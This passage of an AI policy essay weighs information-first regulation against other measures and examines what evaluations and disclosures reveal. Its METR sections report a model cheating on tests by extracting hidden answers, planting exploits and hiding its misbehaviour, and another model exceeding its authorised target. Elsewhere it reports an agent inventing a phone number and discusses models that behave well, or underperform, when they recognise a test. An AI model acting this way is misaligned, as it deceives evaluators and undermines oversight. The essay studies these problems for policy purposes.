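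Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary transparency can mislead because firms reveal what flatters them. A firm that chooses its own redactions can also do this, so someone at the agency has to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. For the most sensitive material, that person needs a security clearance, which CFG says can take recruits from industry six to eighteen months to obtain.

Publishing information can help people do harm. Criminals could choose a model by reading a published evaluation that shows it is good at finding software flaws. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that attackers had used its model Claude in a large espionage campaign with several successful break-ins, and it published an account two months later. CFG cites the case as a reason to invest in cyber defence, which is the kind of response supporters of disclosure hope for. The account also showed other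 attackers that the approach worked. Publication still seems right in this case because the techniques were already familiar. Confidential reporting is better suited to an account of how a model had helped somebody with a new pathogen.

### Evidence-gathering as a reason to delay

A government can also use the collection of evidence as an excuse to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues draw on *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. It describes how industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues show how familiar this reasoning is by quoting three examples without naming the speakers. In 1965, a doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist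 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024, members of Congress urged California's governor to reject SB 1047, arguing partly that the evidence did not yet justify such precautions. S. J. Green, who had helped with British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as its head of research, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

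The resemblance doesn't show that the critics of SB 1047 were insincere or mistaken, since people would have used the same words about a danger that turned out to be imaginary. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp. The tobacco industry was also disputing evidence that existed, since the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer, but if AI progress is fast, convincing evidence may not exist until the harm is close. The space shuttle Challenger, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a better parallel here. It flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers to discount warnings.

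Casper and colleagues' more practical complaint is that calls for evidence seldom say how much would be enough. One article they examine, by seventeen researchers, calls for strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal rules. It sets four milestones, including a taxonomy of AI risks, which they say a published repository of AI risks arguably already provides. If nobody can tell whether a milestone has been reached, people can use it to justify waiting indefinitely. They also object that five of the seventeen researchers had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose. That is a fair reason to read the article more carefully, but it does not refute its argument.

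Information-first policy is partly exposed to the same charge. Casper and colleagues want reporting laws now, but accept that limits on what developers may do can sometimes wait for better evidence. A legislature could pass a reporting law, announce that it had dealt with AI, and put off every later proposal because the data were still coming in. Supporters can reduce this risk by stating in advance which findings would end the wait and by what date they expect an answer.

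Delay can happen without bad faith. The Dutch government asked its scientific council for advice on AI and public values, and the council took three and a half years to produce about 500 pages. According to CFG, those pages never mention large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

### Firms as suppliers of the evidence

Regulators depend on companies for much of what they know about AI. This can lead to what legal scholars call "information capture", in which firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the material they submit. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in public comments to US federal agencies. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, dropped those shorter than two pages and those from mass campaigns, and used a language model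 to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

They found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so firms may leave the legal argument to their associations.

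A few organisations did send the agencies a lot of their own work. Just over half of the commenters in the self-citation analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for about 55% of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, made up 64% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

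Tran and colleagues counted citations but did not measure whether regulators changed their minds, because many of the proposals have not yet become rules. They note that industry still has great advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Public comments are also a poor guide to how mandatory reporting would work. Anyone can comment, so a university can contradict a company. But when a developer reports on its own unreleased model, it chooses the tests and writes the description, and outsiders lack the facts to disagree.

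Casper and colleagues propose having independent assessors write their own reports, protecting whistleblowers, and making developers document whether they give legal protection to outside researchers who test their systems. Independent assessment is among the most expensive of their objectives. Self-reporting by companies is the cheapest programme, but also the easiest for them to shape, so the argument cannot rest on both the low cost of self-reporting and the reliability of outside audits.

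The evidence can also favour one scenario because some harms are easier to record than others. Casper and colleagues note that developers can train a model not to make openly hateful statements, but it may still associate groups of people with different traits in ways that are harder to detect. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research focuses on what models could do and has taught us little about how criminals and other attackers actually use them. They think the most important harms of normal AI include lost jobs, concentrated power and a declining press, which no single incident report would show. A government that built its programme around capability tests would therefore learn more about the dangers of the fast scenario than about those of the gradual one.

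### Rivals who learn from disclosure

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off when people react to it. Suppose a storm will destroy one of two equally valuable houses, and neither owner knows which. They can agree to share the loss, so that neither risks bearing all of it. If a perfect forecast identifies the house before they sign, the owner of the safe house has no reason to agree. Both owners would have preferred in advance that nobody publish the forecast, even though it was free and accurate.

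AI developers could react in a similarly harmful way. Mengesha reports that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He treats this as a rare transparent, conditional rule, but one that loosens a commitment. Under such a rule, news of a rival's progress can lead a developer to weaken the protection around its own model.

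Whether disclosure speeds up a race depends on what the companies believed beforehand. Suppose a developer drops a costly safeguard whenever it puts the chance that a rival has caught up above 50%. At 40%, it keeps the safeguard without disclosure, but disclosure would make it drop the safeguard in the 40% of cases where the rival has caught up. At 60%, it drops the safeguard without disclosure, but disclosure would make it keep the safeguard in the 40% of cases where the rival is behind. Disclosure is therefore most dangerous when companies think their rivals are behind, and it may help when they already think their rivals have caught up.

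Secrecy about dangers also does harm. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. When they did not know where the danger point lay, contributions collapsed, even though the players preferred the outcome in which everyone paid. He attributes this to each player coming to doubt that the others would contribute. This supports publishing evidence about risks, and about how companies intend to respond to them, more than it supports publishing who is ahead.

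That distinction creates a problem for the argument from learning which scenario holds. News that a company's unreleased systems had begun to speed up its own research would be some of the best evidence for the fast scenario, but also some of the most likely to alarm competitors. A confidential report to a government limits the alarm, but it doesn't let the public check the forecasts, as both camps behind the joint essay in Asterisk wanted. Companies already advertise the scores of the models they release, so the conflict mainly concerns internal systems.

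### Capacity that a government may misuse

Libertarians object that a state which has built the capacity to regulate AI will use it whether or not the evidence justifies it. Bullock describes their fear as one of giving the government a hammer and having to trust its agencies not to imagine nails. He admits he cannot promise that there will be no abuse, or that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. He answers that if the public one day demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently and narrowly.

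This answers companies, but it is a weaker answer to a citizen who thinks the restrictions themselves are illegitimate. It also assumes that the agencies will stay expert and reasonably independent. A reader who commented on Bullock's article doubted this, citing a June 2026 US Supreme Court ruling that, by the reader's account, lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

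In the invented example of light and strict rules, take the version where strict rules cause a loss of 60 if progress is gradual. Seeking a warning first and always acting on it then lowers the expected loss by 13.2 compared with light rules. Suppose the new capacity also creates some chance that the government adopts strict rules without any warning. Each such mistake would raise the expected loss by 28.2, so the objection is decisive once that chance exceeds about 47%, when the programme does more harm than good. If the government acts on only half of its warnings, the threshold falls to about 23%. A libertarian therefore has a coherent case if they expect officials to miss real alarms and overreact to imaginary ones, but expecting only some overreaction is not enough unless strict rules would cause an even larger loss.

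This objection applies less to reporting duties than to agencies with wide powers, because a duty to file a report gives officials no power to stop anything.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenario test

To show that information-generating policies are uniquely robust, their supporters would have to compare them with other policies across the same scenarios. CFG has published such a comparison for Europe. It uses the scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, which vary mainly in whether AI-automated research drives fast progress and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control the technology. The study has five stories, and each has two possible endings:

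- Plateau: a shortage of good data and unreliable agents slow progress, and open-weight models spread.
- Big AI: capabilities keep growing at the current pace, and a few companies come to dominate.
- Arms Race: AI becomes a main field of competition between the United States and China, and safety suffers.
- Diplomacy: an accident or strong evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to cooperate.
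- Takeoff: AI systems fully automate their own research, and improvement compounds.

CFG started with a longlist of more than forty policies, drawn mainly from its earlier research. Seven staff members independently rated each policy for urgency, political tractability and difficulty on scales from 1 to 3. They assessed robustness in words rather than scores, describing where a policy would be particularly valuable and where it might backfire. They also stated their overall confidence in each policy and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that it judged to do well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven saw serious risks in particular scenarios, but flagged policies could still be kept.

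The method addresses the right question, and CFG admits that the scores are subjective and only indicative. But one organisation wrote the scenarios, chose the candidates and judged them, and the votes partly measure what seven colleagues liked. CFG claims that its twenty policies perform well in all five scenarios, but its stated criterion only requires value in "multiple" futures. In its published verdicts on robustness, CFG never describes a policy as harmful in any scenario. At worst, it calls a policy less urgent or less relevant. That is hard to believe, since the list includes deregulation and faster permits for data centres. CFG calls those permits critical in Takeoff, but someone who mainly fears losing control of AI in that scenario might want fewer data centres.

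Part of the reason is that CFG asked which policies would strengthen Europe's strategic position, not which would make AI safest for the world. Its scenarios matter too. CFG says there is no business-as-usual future, so none of them tests what happens if AI turns out to matter little and the money is wasted. Cybercrime rises in both endings of Plateau, which makes it hard for cyber defence to do badly. CFG also warns against picking single policies from its list, because leaving some out undermines the rest, but it admits that its ratings ignore how the policies depend on one another.

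The following table gives CFG's ratings for the kept policies closest to information, and for some of their rivals.

| Policy | Urgency | Tractability | Difficulty | Verdict in Plateau | Verdict in Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the EU Code of Practice | 2 | 3 | 1 | Valuable | A foundation that may need stricter additions |
| Verification infrastructure | 2 | 2 | 3 | In less immediate demand | Important |
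| AI safety science | 3 | 3 | 1 | Valuable, less urgent | Essential |
| AI expertise in government | 3 | 2 | 3 | Valuable, lower stakes | Essential |
| AI-powered cyber defence | 3 | 3 | 2 | Valuable | Critical |
| High-security data centres | 2 | 2 | 3 | Useful | Essential |

The list contains no separate duty to report incidents and no general disclosure law for AI developers. The nearest entry is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits its signatories, including most leading developers, to transparency, systemic risk assessments and cybersecurity measures. Verification infrastructure means technical tools, such as tamper-evident logs, that would let one country check what another is doing with AI. Safety science produces knowledge about how models work and fail. The clearest demand for compulsory data is CFG's proposal that the European Commission map which countries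 depend on which computer chip suppliers. CFG also proposes a European AI research institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, but advises against presenting it as an evaluation body because it thinks this would misallocate resources.

The missing entries are only weak evidence against reporting and disclosure. CFG names the twenty policies it kept but not the ones it dropped, so readers cannot tell whether its evaluators rejected an incident-reporting duty or never considered one. They may have seen no need to propose one, since the EU's AI Act already included it. The exercise does undermine the word "uniquely", because CFG found plenty of robust policies whose main product is not information, and it described hiring experts as a condition for carrying out all the others.

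### Measures that work without a later decision

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar result from a different forecast. They recommend resilience, which they define as reducing both the chance that a shock causes harm and the severity of the harm when it comes. A shock might be an attack, or the theft of a powerful model. Their measures fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as democracy, a free press and fair labour markets;
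- building the means for good defences and policy, through research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI;
- measures that help directly in any future, such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and adverse event reporting;
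- promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators, which helps if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

They call the first three groups no-regret policies, and recommend the fourth only cautiously, with a readiness to change course. Transparency and reporting are therefore among several measures with the same claim to robustness. The no-regret label is generous for some of them. Fairer labour markets may help in every scenario, but people disagree about what fairness requires, so the measure could fail their own test of value pluralism.

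These measures differ most in what happens if a government learns nothing about which scenario it is in and makes no further decision. Cyber defence still does well in that case. A hospital that has patched its software is harder to attack whether AI progress stalls or accelerates, and maintaining the defence doesn't require anyone to interpret a trend. CFG recommends that defenders use AI, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, although their scenarios differ. A government could still regret this policy, though. CFG warns that a misconfigured or compromised AI defence system would itself become a valuable target, and that procurement rules slow defenders but not attackers.

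Security for model weights also works without a later decision, and it prevents a theft that cannot be undone, because a stolen file can be copied indefinitely. CFG recommends data centres that meet the third or fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The benefit is greatest in the fast scenario and smaller in Plateau, where capable open-weight models circulate anyway and there is less to steal. Casper and colleagues ask developers only to document their security measures, which can reveal weak security to a court or a regulator but does not replace the security itself.

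The value of expertise in government depends more on what happens afterwards. CFG says experts need decision-making authority to be effective, and warns that hiring them from companies they will regulate requires safeguards against conflicts of interest. But governments make routine decisions about AI in every scenario, such as buying software for hospitals or tax offices, and expert staff improve those decisions even if nobody learns which scenario holds. The UK's AI Security Institute hired people from OpenAI and DeepMind within months. Because of bureaucracy and limits on pay, most of the staff the EU's AI Office hired were more junior.

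Another option is to compensate people after harm occurs. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules for managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that society should prepare to redress them, probably through insurance. Courts and insurers can do this without policymakers first deciding which scenario holds. But insurance cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe that also ruins the insurer. Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, so Howell's alternative would benefit from incident reporting.

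Reporting and disclosure have some effect even without a government decision. They put developers under pressure from lawsuits, and they let a developer that reads about a competitor's failure fix the same flaw in its own product. This helps with ordinary harms that recur, but much less with a rare disaster, which may have no earlier failure to learn from. Evaluations have a similar effect if the developer fixes the problems they find, and almost none if it releases the model without fixing them.

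Cost also affects which measures governments choose. Mengesha points out that resilience is a public good. Its benefits spread across society while its costs fall on the few who provide it, so everyone has a reason to let others pay. A reporting law costs the treasury little because developers do most of the work, whereas cyber defence and secure data centres need public money. Governments may therefore prefer reporting even when defence would protect people better.

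Information policies and resilience policies need the same expert staff. The engineers who could check a developer's safety report could also test the defences of a power grid. Reading the reports can show which defences matter most, which is useful if officials are likely to act on what they learn. A government that doubts it will ever act on the reports should send the engineers to the power grid first.

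## What evaluations can reveal

The third premise, that information-generating policies yield evidence that differs between scenarios, is easiest to check for evaluations because they produce numbers. Some of those numbers changed enormously in the year after the joint essay of November 2025, but even a large change in a score can be consistent with more than one scenario.

### Likelihood ratios

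The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between two scenarios. It is the probability of the evidence in one scenario divided by its probability in the other. Multiplying someone's prior odds on the scenarios by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence looks.

Suppose again that a government gives fast progress a 30% chance and gradual progress 70%, or odds of 3 to 7. If AI models are 90% likely to master some benchmark by 2028 under fast progress and 80% likely under gradual progress, the ratio is 1.125, and mastery raises the probability of fast progress only from 30% to about 33%. Now suppose the government asks instead whether models master the benchmark within a year of its release, which it considers 60% likely under fast progress and 20% likely under gradual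 progress. The ratio is then 3, and success raises the probability of fast progress to 56%. The same benchmark can therefore provide weak or strong evidence, depending on which result the government looks at.

Additional benchmarks often add little new evidence, because a single improvement in the models tends to raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Ten results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would give a combined ratio of about 3.2 only if they were independent.

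### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark saturates when AI systems match or beat human experts on it, after which its scores can hardly measure further improvement. In the joint essay in Asterisk, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would beat the best people on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought the same could happen with all three versions of ARC-AGI, which tests how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI systems at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. So neither a perfect benchmark score nor a failed booking in the next few years would do much to show which camp is right.

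OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra beat two of the hardest tests in September 2026. One was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, that it had then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can hardly explain most of the gap.

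The best frontier model had scored about 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 test when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 and 99.9% at a cost of $19,000. The difference comes from the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness, which produced the lower score, lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. An official's view of whether the test can still measure progress would therefore depend on which score they saw.

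The speed of these gains is better evidence than saturation, but it mainly counts against a plateau. It separates the two camps less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor think product development and adoption limit the speed of AI, and they can accept rapid improvement in the models. They also think benchmarks are poor stand-ins for real work. In their view, a system that resolves the software problems in SWE-bench better than any person may still be unable to replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but estimates that it is smaller. It treats RE-Bench and HCAST, two collections of software and machine-learning tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The two camps would therefore attach different likelihood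 ratios to the same score, and more scores of the same kind won't resolve that disagreement.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed a measure that is easier to interpret than a percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model would complete in half of its attempts. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

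A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at many two-hour jobs. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, and the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, do worse on messier work.

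The *AI 2027* team regards METR's time-horizon measure as the best available for extrapolation, so its flaws matter to the dispute over scenarios. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will transform society, since the tasks are unrealistic and the human testers are a small, biased sample. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, makes a narrower criticism. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. When Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling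 time can hide uneven progress.

By early 2026 the measure was also running out of hard tasks. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by its February progress report METR (2026) considered even the larger set nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra writes that her prediction already looked too low, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there were few very long tasks and METR had often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. Lee (2026), in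 *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

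| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's abilities, especially if the worry is that it will break into computer systems. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding it removes several of the long tasks METR learns most from. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. One estimate is below Cotra's range for December 2026, and the other two are already above it.

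METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but it gives a government little help in learning whether progress has departed from the trend, because it assumes the trend has continued.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI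 evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Evidence from inside the companies was just as mixed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that METR's horizon greatly overstates what AI does on real research, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours was only 46% in October. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI), points out that this acceleration is clear only when unreleased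 models are included. An evaluation programme that covers only released models could therefore miss some of the best evidence for the fast scenario.

### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI agents can do. If a task is precise enough to grade automatically, developers can also train a model to do it, so a high score may not reflect a wider skill. A capable agent can also fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Since repeating a $1,000 task hundreds of times is too expensive, benchmarks tend to use cheap tasks and report average performance, which is a poor guide to the best an agent can do.

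Kapoor and his colleagues therefore recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which evaluators give an agent one long task, or a few, usually in a real setting. People may help when something unrelated to the skill being tested blocks the agent, and researchers study the record of its actions in detail. Earlier projects of this kind include a C compiler that Claude agents wrote for about $20,000 and a small office shop that Anthropic had Claude run. Evaluators often failed to define what they were measuring or to publish their records, so the group set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such tests regularly and to a common standard.

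In the first CRUX experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were mainly interested in the bureaucracy, which included security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple. They ran two rehearsals and spent about eight hours and $50 on the set-up. The agent then took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $991, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on the agent's repeated checks of whether Apple had decided. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised these checks without prompting and cut their cost from $35 an hour to $3.

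People stepped in five times. Four of those interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash, but the fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one, which the researchers discovered only later, in the logs. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store listing included a badly formatted screenshot. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing the results, because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in bulk.

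Kapoor and colleagues admit that a single run cannot show how reliably an agent succeeds. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so the method cannot rank models. Repeating the task a year later would not be a fair comparison either, because the agent might find more solutions online. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment did not show how the agent would handle a rejection.

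The result helps Apple, which can prepare for spam whichever scenario holds, but it is weaker evidence about which one does. Both camps could have predicted that an agent would publish a simple app with a little help, since both expect AI to manage more and more tasks while still making odd mistakes. A series of such tests would be more informative if the need for help fell quickly on harder tasks. In the essay version of the paper, also called *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the group planned a new test every one or two months, and the subjects listed included automated AI research, where the camps' expectations differ most.

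### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave differently as a result. The CRUX team told its agent about the test, partly because hiding a test from a capable model is becoming impractical. They also argue that awareness matters less when testing capability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested.

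The same reasoning doesn't apply to a failure, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. It also doesn't apply to tests of behaviour. Suppose a harmless model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass is then 4.75 times as likely from the harmless model. If the dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it will pass 60% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. A fail is still eight times as likely from the dangerous model, down from 16 times. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones.

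Improvements in a model's behaviour on tests are hard to interpret. In June METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment and had some openly bad tendencies, including hiding its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that these tendencies were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. It warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, had done so 48% of the time. Better training could explain that result, but Astra could also have learned to recognise this kind of test. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence from ordinary use and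 access to the company's internal systems, which METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot provide.

### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Companies have often used evaluations to argue that a model is not dangerous, and some of their safety policies make protections depend on the results. This argument works only when the model fails: if it cannot do a simple version of a dangerous task, it probably cannot do the full version. Once it passes every simple version, the score sets only a lower bound on its ability. Some evaluators now argue that existing benchmarks can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which says that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automating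 its own research. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Their opinion is informed, but outsiders have reason to doubt a company's survey of its own staff.

Evaluators can write harder tests, as METR did, but tests with longer tasks take more labor to prepare. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models may saturate the test soon after it is ready. Failures on open-ended work still put some upper limit on what models can do. If no model can design a useful evaluation, full automation of AI research is probably some way off, but that failure is much weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

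Whether a model's failure on a test is reassuring thus depends on assumptions about the test. In *Declare and Justify*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the main ones. For an existing model, evaluators assume that they have thought of every way it could cause harm, that if it could do the dangerous task it could also do the test task, and that they have drawn out its full ability. Using today's models to forecast future ones requires further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, with a large enough gap in computing power between them for developers to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think some of these assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, because evaluators can study what criminals know and give themselves better access to the model than criminals would have. They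 see no current way to justify several of the assumptions for an AI system that acts on its own, since it might find routes to harm that no person has considered.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, except where publication would be dangerous, and to justify them to independent experts. If the justification is inadequate, development should stop. Publishing the assumptions places little burden on developers and helps the public judge how far to trust a reassuring result. A rule that halts development would be much harder to call no-regret. Barnett and Thiergart want high-risk development to continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they believe many cannot currently meet even a lower standard. Applied strictly, the rule could stop frontier development now, which would be a serious mistake if progress is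 gradual. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible "Validity Case", in which the evidence required depends on how severe possible errors are, whether they can be reversed and what alternatives are available. This approach is easier to defend in every scenario, but it leaves much more to the assessor's judgement.

### Choosing what to measure

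Most benchmarks measure what is easy to grade. In 2021, Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed starting instead with a map, drawn by experts, of which advances depend on which others. The experts then look for milestones on which many later developments depend. Cremer and Whittlestone call these milestones canaries, after the birds miners took underground to warn them of bad air, and evaluators should watch them most closely. The method assumes that a dangerous ability cannot arrive before its supposed forerunner, which, according to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can yet rigorously justify. A bad map would give false reassurance, but drawing one at least forces experts to say in advance what they expect to see.

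The two camps could use the same method to find evidence that would show which of their futures is happening. In the joint essay, they said they were already working together on measures to do this. CRUX is the nearest candidate, since Kapoor and Narayanan both work on it and its team has a range of expectations about AI. But none of the *AI 2027* authors signed the CRUX paper, and it does not specify which results would favour which future, so it falls short of the work the essay described.

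A reader who commented on the joint essay asked a better question, which was whether the *AI 2027* scenario could still happen if AI did 60 or 70% of the work of AI research while people still supplied the ideas and chose the direction. If it could not, METR's tests of judgement would give good early warning, because rapid improvement on them would be much more likely in the fast scenario. The models' poor results in November 2026 favour the gradual scenario only slightly, since a model can be bad at a task shortly before it becomes good at it.

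Everyday reliability would separate the camps more clearly, but perhaps too late. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to overcome failures like the bungled flight booking, plausibly within five years of the essay and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Yet continued failure until the end of 2029 would be consistent with both views, and the *AI 2027* team's earliest median date for strong AGI is 2030. A government that waited for this evidence might get it only after the systems it was meant to warn about had arrived.

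## What incident reports and company disclosures can reveal

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody was testing for, whereas evaluations cover only the tasks that somebody thought of in advance. Company disclosures can cover unreleased models and how a developer uses them in its own research. The third premise requires both access to these facts and evidence that looks different in different scenarios.

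### From an event to a shared lesson

A government can learn from an incident only after people detect it, classify it as one that counts, report it, investigate its cause, and share the findings with people who can use them. If each of these five steps succeeded four times in five, only about a third of incidents would get through all of them.

Incidents are hardest to detect when the harm looks ordinary. An accountant who pays a forged invoice may never learn that an AI model wrote it. Deciding whether an event counts as an incident takes judgement, and the developer usually makes that decision about its own product. Even a prompt report may contain too little information to investigate. California's SB 53, available in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety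 incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the law sets out no procedure for finding the cause of an incident.

### Counts without a measure of use

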